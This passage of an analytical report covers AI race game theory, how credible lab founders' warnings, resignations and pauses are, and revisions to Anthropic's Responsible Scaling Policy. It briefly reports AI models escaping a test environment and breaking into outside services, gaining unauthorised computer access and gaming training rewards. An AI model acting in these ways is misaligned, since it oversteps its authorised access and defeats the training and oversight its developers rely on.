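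In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing for ever is an equilibrium only if a rival takes more than 15 years on average to respond. A firm gains 50 per cent a year from its own progress and loses 25 per cent from its rival's, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The hazard is 1 per year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. The hazard is so high that an endless race is worth very little, and a firm would accept a long wait for its rival's response in order to escape it.

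With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends in a stop, at least if some conditions on profits and hazard hold far into the race. However, each firm would rather stop second, because the second firm advances a little further before news of the first stop reaches it and earns more afterwards. Both are therefore tempted to wait, which economists call a war of attrition. When news travels fast, the reward for waiting is small but the danger is unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh find that when delays are already short, the average distance the frontier moves past the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

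Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", though a firm that simply saw no danger would behave in the same way. In their example the hazard is already past the threshold, so two firms that trusted each other completely would want to stop at once. How much trust they need depends on how quickly news travels. If the average delay is two years, their formulas give these three zones:

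| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They never stop, in any equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race for ever |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing |

In the middle zone, each firm is willing to stop at an agreed moment but not to stop first. In the highest zone, two rational firms might still race forever, but the probability of this falls quickly as trust increases. If each firm gives the other a 50 per cent chance of being rational, the probability of an endless race is at most about 4 per cent.

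A threshold of 17 per cent confidence in a rival is low, but these thresholds depend heavily on the extreme hazard. If the hazard is 0.6 per year instead of 1 and nothing else changes, the middle zone disappears, and firms stop only if their confidence in the rival is above about 38 per cent.

Faster detection of a rival's stop can at first make an early stop harder. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day. Either could keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the other did stop, waiting for proof prolongs the danger. If the other never stops, the firm that waited has at least kept its place. Faster detection shortens the extra time in danger, but the protection against a rival that never stops is as valuable as before. Once that extra time is short enough, both firms wait for proof, so neither stops.

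Suppose there is about an 8 per cent chance that the rival is rational. If news that one firm has stopped takes more than about 28 months on average to reach the other, both stopping on the same day is a possible equilibrium. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, stopping on the same day is not an equilibrium, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival would respond so quickly. Partly effective inspection could therefore be worse than none for firms hoping to stop together. A founder who leaves alone is stopping first and always benefits from faster news.

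All of this assumes that firms cannot restart. If they can, the upper threshold no longer holds, because a firm's threat to resume may support either a longer race or an earlier stop. Fudenberg and Koh's follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause and choose their speed.

### How far a rival slows down

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* either race at full speed or stop. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead lets each lab choose what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each lab also reserves 5 per cent for safety research and uses what remains to serve customers. The race starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys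 the value of every lab.

Suppose one of *N* equal labs speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. If every lab did the same, the industry's cumulative hazard over the whole race would rise by *V*. Each lab accounts for 1/*N* of that hazard, so one lab speeding up alone adds only *V*/*N*. In return, it receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*, and has a better chance of winning the prize.

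Let *κ* measure how strongly the prize depends on finishing early. With *N* equal labs, a month's lead raises the chance of winning by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a fraction of everything the lab expects to earn, this is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

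*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a prize worth half of the industry's value. The hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month, so a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If a common rule bound all three labs, they would weigh the whole hazard against the discount rate alone, and a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. No such rule exists, since the White House accord does not limit speed.

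The 8.3 per cent hurdle is based on assumptions, not measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and chose the value of *κ* that produces this result. The other main inputs, an 18-month race at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at that speed, come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance instead, the hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month.

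Subject to those caveats, the table shows the model's results when one of three labs cuts its research and the other two respond, and when all three make the same cut. If no lab cuts its research, each spends 50 per cent on it and the risk is 75 per cent.

| One lab's research share | Each rival's response | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
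| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the top row, which is close to an exit, one lab almost halts its research and its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The smaller cuts achieve a slightly larger share of the common rule's reduction, 28 and 30 per cent, but mainly because the rule itself achieves less in those cases.

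Only about 4 of the 18 points come from the rivals slowing down. Gan treats the three labs as separate and equal sources of danger, so if one almost stops and the others carry on exactly as before, the risk still falls to about 61 per cent. The rivals' slowdown then lowers it to 57. Most of the benefit of leaving in this model therefore depends on the assumption that each lab adds its own danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume the opposite, and in their model a lab that leaves while its rival keeps racing removes none of the risk.

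It is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth. If the danger is that a system of a given capability escapes control, three labs with such systems create three chances for an escape, as Gan assumes. If the danger comes mostly from reaching that capability for the first time, the leading lab's departure would delay the danger until the next lab caught up, while a trailing lab's departure would change little.

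In Gan's figures for a race with only two labs, the labs spend 11 per cent on research and the risk is 53 per cent, so an exit looks somewhat more useful than the near-halt in the table. The difference comes from how Gan scales the hazard. At any given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are, so going from three labs to two doesn't directly reduce the danger. But each remaining lab then accounts for half of the hazard instead of a third, and it counts that larger share, which lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to 5.0 per cent a month.

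If each lab instead kept its original third of the hazard, the two-lab hurdle would be 7.5 per cent under Gan's alternative formula. The two rivals of a lab that has almost stopped face roughly the same hurdle, which is why they slow to 35 per cent rather than 11 per cent. The 53 per cent figure would be a fair estimate for an exit only if the departing lab's share of the hazard passed to its rivals, perhaps along with its staff and chips.

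A slight slowdown by one lab can even make its rivals speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if its chance of winning was small, each further month of lead now adds more to that chance than before, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that when *N* labs are moving at nearly equal speeds, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, where *B* is what a lab is worth without the prize, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at three times *B*, which is exactly the threshold for three labs, so a slight slowdown by one leaves the others' speeds unchanged. With four labs, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times *B* for rivals to slow down.

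The model has some limits that matter when a lab leaves. Each lab picks one research share for the whole race, so it can't change its plans if a rival leaves halfway through. The model also omits revenue from customers. In practice, a departing lab's customers would move to its competitors, whose research could then grow.

### Followed, ignored or exploited

Rivals are most likely to follow an exit when they were already close to wanting to stop. In the worked case, a lab that leaves at year 5 gives its rival the assurance it needed, and the rival stops the same day. A lab that leaves at year 2 gives the same assurance, but the rival does not yet want to stop. Earlier exits would do more good if rivals followed them, but rivals have less reason to follow.

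The rival also has to hear about the exit and expect it to last. Hearing about it should be easier, because a lab that leaves for safety reasons has a strong incentive to publicise its exit. Even OpenAI's restart of training in October 2026, which it had less reason to advertise, became public within 22 days. At a hazard of 10 per cent a year, an extra 22 days of racing adds only about 0.6 percentage points of risk. Expecting the exit to last is harder because real labs can restart, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

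Rivals may slow down without stopping. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A rival under less pressure can move resources from speed to safety. An announcement the firm could quietly reverse would not relieve that pressure.

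Rivals ignore an exit when further progress still benefits them more than the danger harms them, or when they think someone else will race regardless. Bessent's remark about China expresses the second belief. If one competitor will never stop, an American lab's departure doesn't make stopping any safer for the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when enough firms compete, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Persuading such a firm that AI is dangerous wouldn't be enough to make it leave, because it may already agree.

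Rivals can exploit an exit when the departing lab leaves behind something they can use, most obviously chips. In the same model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of disaster when there are few firms, because the firms can do more safety work as well as move faster, but they raise it above a critical number of firms. A departing lab could avoid this problem for a while by leaving its data centres idle or selling them to someone outside AI, at considerable cost to its owners. The lab's position in the race also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when the teams know one another's capabilities, a leader's exit makes the race more dangerous only if the next team has a smaller lead than the leader had.

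An exit could also affect what rivals do by changing how dangerous they think the race is, which these models mostly leave out. Fudenberg and Koh's firms and Gan's labs already know the danger, so they learn nothing about it from a departure. A real rival is unsure and might take the departure as evidence. Suppose the true hazard in the worked case is 0.04*t* per year, but the rival believes it is 0.02*t*. Without that evidence, the rival races until year 5, with a 39 per cent chance of disaster by then. If a founder's departure corrected its estimate, it would stop at year 2.5, with a 12 per cent chance of disaster by then. But the rival would revise its estimate only if it believed the founder had left because of the danger, and founders leave companies for many other reasons.

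## What warnings, resignations and pauses reveal about motive

Observers have to infer a founder's motive from words and acts that a different motive could also have produced. A founder may publish a warning out of worry or to get attention. Economists have separate theories for statements that require no sacrifice and acts that require a large one.

### What free statements can convey

Cheap talk sometimes carries information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that messages tend to be more informative when the two want similar things. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but the receiver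 might as well ignore the message if their interests are directly opposed.

A standard example shows where the ranges come from. Suppose the danger of AI lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the public chooses a level of caution to match its best estimate. A founder knows the true danger but wants the public to be 0.1 more cautious than the danger warrants, perhaps because caution would burden competitors. If the public believed exact figures, the founder would add 0.1 to each, so the public can't believe them. But it can believe "low" and "high" if "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it. The public then responds with the midpoint of each range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A founder who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 the founder prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 the response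 to "high", so the founder reports the range truthfully.

For a bias of *b*, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no dividing line works and the public learns nothing. By this logic, people might reasonably believe a founder who says AI is very dangerous but ignore the exact probability the founder gives. However, the example assumes the public knows the founder's bias. People who argue about AI founders disagree about that bias, so they look for evidence in what founders do.

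### When an act separates the sincere from the insincere

The economist Michael Spence shared the 2001 Nobel prize partly for showing that informed people may take "observable and costly actions" to make their private knowledge believable, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences put it in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001). His best-known example is education. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but less able people find studying harder, so a degree can identify the able applicants even if it taught them nothing useful.

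A founder's act reveals motive if a sincere founder would gain more than they lose by it and an insincere one would not. Let *G* be what either founder gains by being believed, *s* what a sincere founder loses by acting, and *i* what an insincere one loses. The act separates the two when *s* < *G* < *i*. For example, if the act is resigning and *G* is 10, *s* is 6 and *i* is 15, only the sincere founder resigns. If publicity raises *G* to 20, both resign, and resigning no longer distinguishes them.

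A sincere founder may give up less by resigning because they have come to dislike the work. Fear of a catastrophe makes only a small difference by itself. Shares would be worth nothing after one, but a founder who puts the chance at 10 per cent should value them only about a tenth lower. Most of the gap between *s* and *i* must therefore come from conscience.

The timing of a sacrifice also matters. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a government can show it is serious. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it only if it backs down, such as making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this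 also creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the model's reasoning against bluffing does not always hold in practice.

A founder who gives up shares sinks a cost, while one who signs a contract to pay a large penalty for returning to AI ties their own hands. A single act can do both, as the political scientist Slantchev argues about military moves. For example, a lab that sells its data centres at a loss loses money immediately and would have to pay again to return.

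CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in 2023 and included two further kinds of cost. Instalment costs are incurred over time, as with continuing inspections of a lab's chips. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the signaller may recover them later, as with money spent on making models easier to interpret. Quek tested all four kinds experimentally in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. That may help labs, since much safety spending is a reducible cost.

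### From behaviour to belief

An observer can use Bayes' rule to convert these differences in behaviour into a probability that a founder is sincere. Suppose there are 100 sincere founders and 100 insincere ones, so an observer who knows nothing else gives any one of them a 50 per cent chance of being sincere. If 95 of the sincere founders and 90 of the insincere ones issue a warning, then 95 of the 185 who warn are sincere, and a warning raises the estimate to about 51 per cent. If 40 of the sincere founders and only 10 of the insincere ones take some other action, then 40 of the 50 who take it are sincere, and that action raises the estimate to 80 per cent.

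Only the ratio between the two rates matters. It is about 1.06 for the warning and 4 for the act. Seeing the act would raise an observer's estimate from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. Repeating the warning adds little. Ten warnings would raise a 50 per cent estimate to 63 per cent if each were independent evidence, but a founder who warns once for show will probably do so again.

What founders don't do is also evidence of their motives. In this example, a founder who never issues a warning has only a 33 per cent chance of being sincere, so silence is stronger evidence than a warning. A founder who does not take the costly act has a 40 per cent chance, a fairly small drop because most sincere founders don't take it either.

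### Are the warnings marketing?

People who suspect the warnings are marketing can plausibly explain why insincere founders would issue them so often. Calling a product powerful enough to threaten humanity makes it sound extremely capable, which helps a company that is about to sell shares. Regulation could also favour the largest labs. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026, and a start-up might struggle to comply with a rule requiring one. Signing a public appeal commits a founder to very little. Elon Musk signed one for a six-month pause in 2023 and launched an AI company within months. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* argues that labs can pose as "champions of safety" without taking much initiative.

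A critique summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of lobbying against strong regulation and of pushing the frontier after giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not. If the lobbying charge is true, it strengthens the suspicion that Anthropic's warnings are advertising and weakens the suspicion that they are meant to bring in strict rules that keep out competitors. The company could still want mild rules that cost small firms more.

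One reply is that many people with no AI company to promote share the fear. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems.

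Another reply is that companies play down their fears in public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt" in a post reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI's potential* (2026). Coxon said executives choose sensible phrasing for the press and express fear privately. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said senior employees are more worried than junior ones. Outsiders can't check either statement, but both men were in a position to know.

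The content of a warning can also make it more credible. A company may benefit from calling its models dangerous, but it is much harder to see how it benefits from admitting that it doesn't know how to control them. Evan Hubinger, replying to Coxon, wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. This brought bad publicity, including a response by the writer Cal Newport titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An insincere company would rarely let a senior employee say this a few weeks before a share sale, so the statement is considerably better evidence of sincerity than a general warning. But it is evidence mainly about Hubinger and his colleagues, and only indirectly about the founders.

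A founder can be afraid of AI and also notice that saying so is good for business. Dividing founders into sincere and insincere is a simplification, and much of the argument over whether warnings are marketing depends on the assumption that each warning has a single motive.

### Three people who left

Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon each left a leading AI developer and warned about the technology. None of them had founded the company they left, so their departures are only indirect evidence of what a founder's departure would reveal about motive.

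Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its risks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Hinton once thought general AI was decades away but had come to expect it sooner, and that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton was 75 and said that it was also time to retire, so leaving was not much of a sacrifice. But he had no rival lab to promote and little obvious reason to exaggerate. In Sobel and Crawford's terms, his bias was small, and a speaker with a small bias can be believable without sacrificing anything.

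Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI's exit documents threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting at risk what he described as about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the terms became public in May, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. His refusal is still just as strong a signal, because he expected to lose the shares when he made it. It also meets the separating condition unusually well, because all he gained by refusing was the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which matters a great deal to someone with a warning to give and hardly at all to someone merely changing jobs.

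Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. According to Nolan, the company was reportedly preparing to list at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, perhaps as early as mid-October. Most people who wanted a different job, or wanted to become famous by leaving this one, would have waited two more months for the shares. The timing is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the resignation itself. But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, and four months' work is little to leave behind compared with what a founder has put in.

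| | Gave up or risked | Kept | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | A post at Google, near retirement | His reputation and independence | Continued to warn publicly |
| Kokotajlo | Most of his family's wealth | The shares, after OpenAI backed down | Forecast AI's development at a non-profit |
| Coxon | Anthropic shares due in two months | OpenAI shares | Said he was leaving the industry |

Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. The reasoning he attributed to Anthropic's staff is roughly the argument for staying in the race, which he no longer accepted. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors,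 but he worried that pressure would lead it to cut corners later.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counts the lost shares in Coxon's favour but complains that his warning was vague, with no documents and no specific failures for a regulator to act on. This is a fair criticism of the warning's usefulness but a weaker reason to doubt his sincerity, since a person can honestly fear something that has not happened yet. Others suspected a publicity campaign. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, but adds that anyone leaving with a message would arrange such an interview.

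Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI gave a very similar warning and had about 6 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to timing, since the public had already turned against data centres when Coxon wrote, and partly to a cascade, in which people believe a claim because they keep hearing it. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the larger audience doesn't show that Coxon was more believable than Leike.

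The replies from colleagues are more informative. Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's central claim while they still worked at Anthropic, and Joe Benton, another researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* suggests that Coxon and Hubinger saw the same trap but only Coxon took it as a reason to leave. If so, Hubinger is one of the sincere people who don't resign. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Paddo judges that this "cost nothing and changed nothing", since Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary and Amodei's plan let training continue. Agreeing with a critic just before a share sale may have cost something, but far less than acting on the criticism would have.

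### A model held back

Companies can send costly signals too. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on 7 April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Project Glasswing gave selected technology partners time to repair their systems before other developers had similar models.

Anthropic gave up sales for as long as it withheld Mythos from general release, which in CSET's terms is an instalment cost. But the restriction also benefited the company. It advertised the model's abilities, strengthened ties with partners, and avoided the blame that would have followed if criminals had used Mythos to attack a hospital, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

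Restricting a model also became a weaker signal of motive as other labs adopted the practice. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice of an article in TIME, describes leading companies increasingly restricting their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind and Mythos. If 40 per cent of sincere labs and 10 per cent of insincere ones restrict a model, a restriction raises the estimated probability that a lab is sincere from 50 per cent to 80. If the rates become 90 and 70 per cent, it raises the estimate only to 56. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists such changes in a signal's meaning, which occur as people respond to incentives, among the main problems for companies trying to show good intentions. A restriction may still be good for safety even when it is weak evidence of a lab's motive.

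### Two training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers in three tests. Both companies stopped some training afterwards.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
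| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests |
| How long | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Several weeks, with some tasks still on hold at the end of August |
| Stated purpose | To secure research systems and expand monitoring | To build automatic monitoring for risky tasks |
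| When disclosed | 18 August | 31 August |
| Cost | "Great cost and delays", but no figure | No figure |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to only the riskier tasks within the training of unreleased models, though some news reports said that the company had paused the training itself. Anthropic also disclosed the halt late. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Anthropic later said that it had halted the riskier tasks for several weeks after the July incidents, so it was probably in the middle of a partial pause when it made the August statement.

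OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. On the same day, according to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

Nobody outside the companies knows what the pauses cost. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) gives an expert estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but only for the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack. The pause itself might have cost much more or much less. The cost matters because both companies stood to gain by looking careful. OpenAI was reportedly hoping for a valuation above $1 trillion. If a reputation for safety raised that by even 0.1 per cent, the increase would be worth $1 billion, and a pause that cost less would pay for itself even at a company that cared nothing about safety.

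OpenAI had other selfish reasons to pause. A second escape could have brought lawsuits and tighter regulation. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's own policy had also promised a pause at a certain level of danger, so carrying on would have openly broken that promise. If, say, 70 per cent of sincere labs and 50 per cent of insincere ones would have paused in these circumstances, the pause raises a 50 per cent estimate that OpenAI is sincere to about 58 per cent.

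Anthropic's account also describes earlier decisions that no public incident had forced. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. In principle, such private acts are better evidence of motive than an announced pause, because a company does not do them to impress the public. But the public learned about them from Anthropic, which chose when to describe them. Faulty training tasks also produce worse products, so a lab with no interest in safety would want to fix many of the same faults.

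Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Adler was talking about safety, but the same changes would also make a pause better evidence of motive. Observers could check how much work had stopped, and a lab that had announced its rule in advance couldn't pause only when it was convenient.

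### Sincere people who come back

People who give up a great deal to leave an AI lab may still return to the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and formed a company in 2021 that became one of its main rivals. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to found OpenAI and led its research as chief scientist, left in May 2024, when people there were at odds over safety. About five weeks later he announced a new company to build superintelligence. Jan Leike left OpenAI the same week as Sutskever and joined Anthropic before the end of May. They may all have been sincere, since a person who fears that careless developers will build dangerous AI has a motive both to leave a careless lab and to start a more careful one.

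Sunk costs do not prevent a founder from returning. Coxon cannot recover the Anthropic shares, but if another lab offered new ones, the loss of the old ones would be no reason to refuse. Suppose half of sincere founders who leave stay out for good, and only a tenth of insincere ones do. An observer who thinks a departing founder is 50 per cent likely to be sincere should expect a 30 per cent chance that the exit will last. If the founder has also given up a fortune, and the observer therefore raises the estimate of sincerity to 80 per cent, that chance rises only to 42 per cent. Complete certainty about the founder's sincerity would raise it to 50 per cent. To raise it further, the founder would need to arrange to lose something if they return.

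## Written promises to stop and how they were revised

AI companies have mostly tried to bind themselves by publishing policies that name the conditions under which they would stop. A published policy makes it easier to catch a company breaking its promise, but it doesn't remove the reasons for breaking it, which tend to be strongest when those conditions are met.

### Why sincere plans get abandoned

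Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when someone announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. One example in Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) is a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and so announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer paying for defences to letting them flood, so they build there and the government pays.

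A lab's promise to pause is similar because the benefits come first. Safety-minded researchers join, critics relent, and legislators feel less need to act. The sacrifice comes later, when a new model is ready to train and rivals are close behind. Suppose the lab would lose 10 units by keeping the promise and 4 by breaking it, counting bad publicity, departing staff and the founder's shame. Breaking the promise leaves the lab 6 units better off, so observers should expect it to do so, however sincere the founder was at the start. The promise becomes credible only if the lab would lose more than 10 units by breaking it.

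In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose. He pointed out that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, without which they could hardly borrow money, because no lender would trust a borrower it couldn't take to court. Rivals and members of the public usually can't sue to hold a lab to its published safety policy.

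### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case because the company has kept every version public. The first version, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each requiring stricter safeguards, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

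Anthropic said it would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months, using tests designed to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model set off a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training and investigate. If the danger proved real, it would not resume training until the safeguards were in place. It would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an account of the policy written in response to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting these rules "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps their most notable aspect.

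Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models posing a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The main text allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would argue its case in public as far as possible.

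Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's mission. Anthropic expected most amendments to be "incremental", but they needed no approval from outside the company.

### From version 2 to version 3

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) widened the exception that let the company respond to rivals' conduct. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

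Smaller changes followed, according to Anthropic's online version history (2026). Version 2.0 had already extended the testing interval from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to withstand, and it activated the level 3 safeguards the same month. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

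Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment. The company separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer of a model that can automate AI research should show that even a leading state could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep fuller records of its AI development and test its models more thoroughly.

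Two kinds of document replaced the pause commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain why the company thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If that argument relies heavily on rivals being dangerous whether or not Anthropic continues, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The existing level 3 safeguards stayed in place.

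Williams and Freund say Anthropic reversed its starting point. It used to start from strict safeguards, which it might loosen if rivals were lax. It now starts from looser ones, which it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### The promises that depend on competitors

The conditions for tightening are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

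| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, delaying if necessary |
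| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

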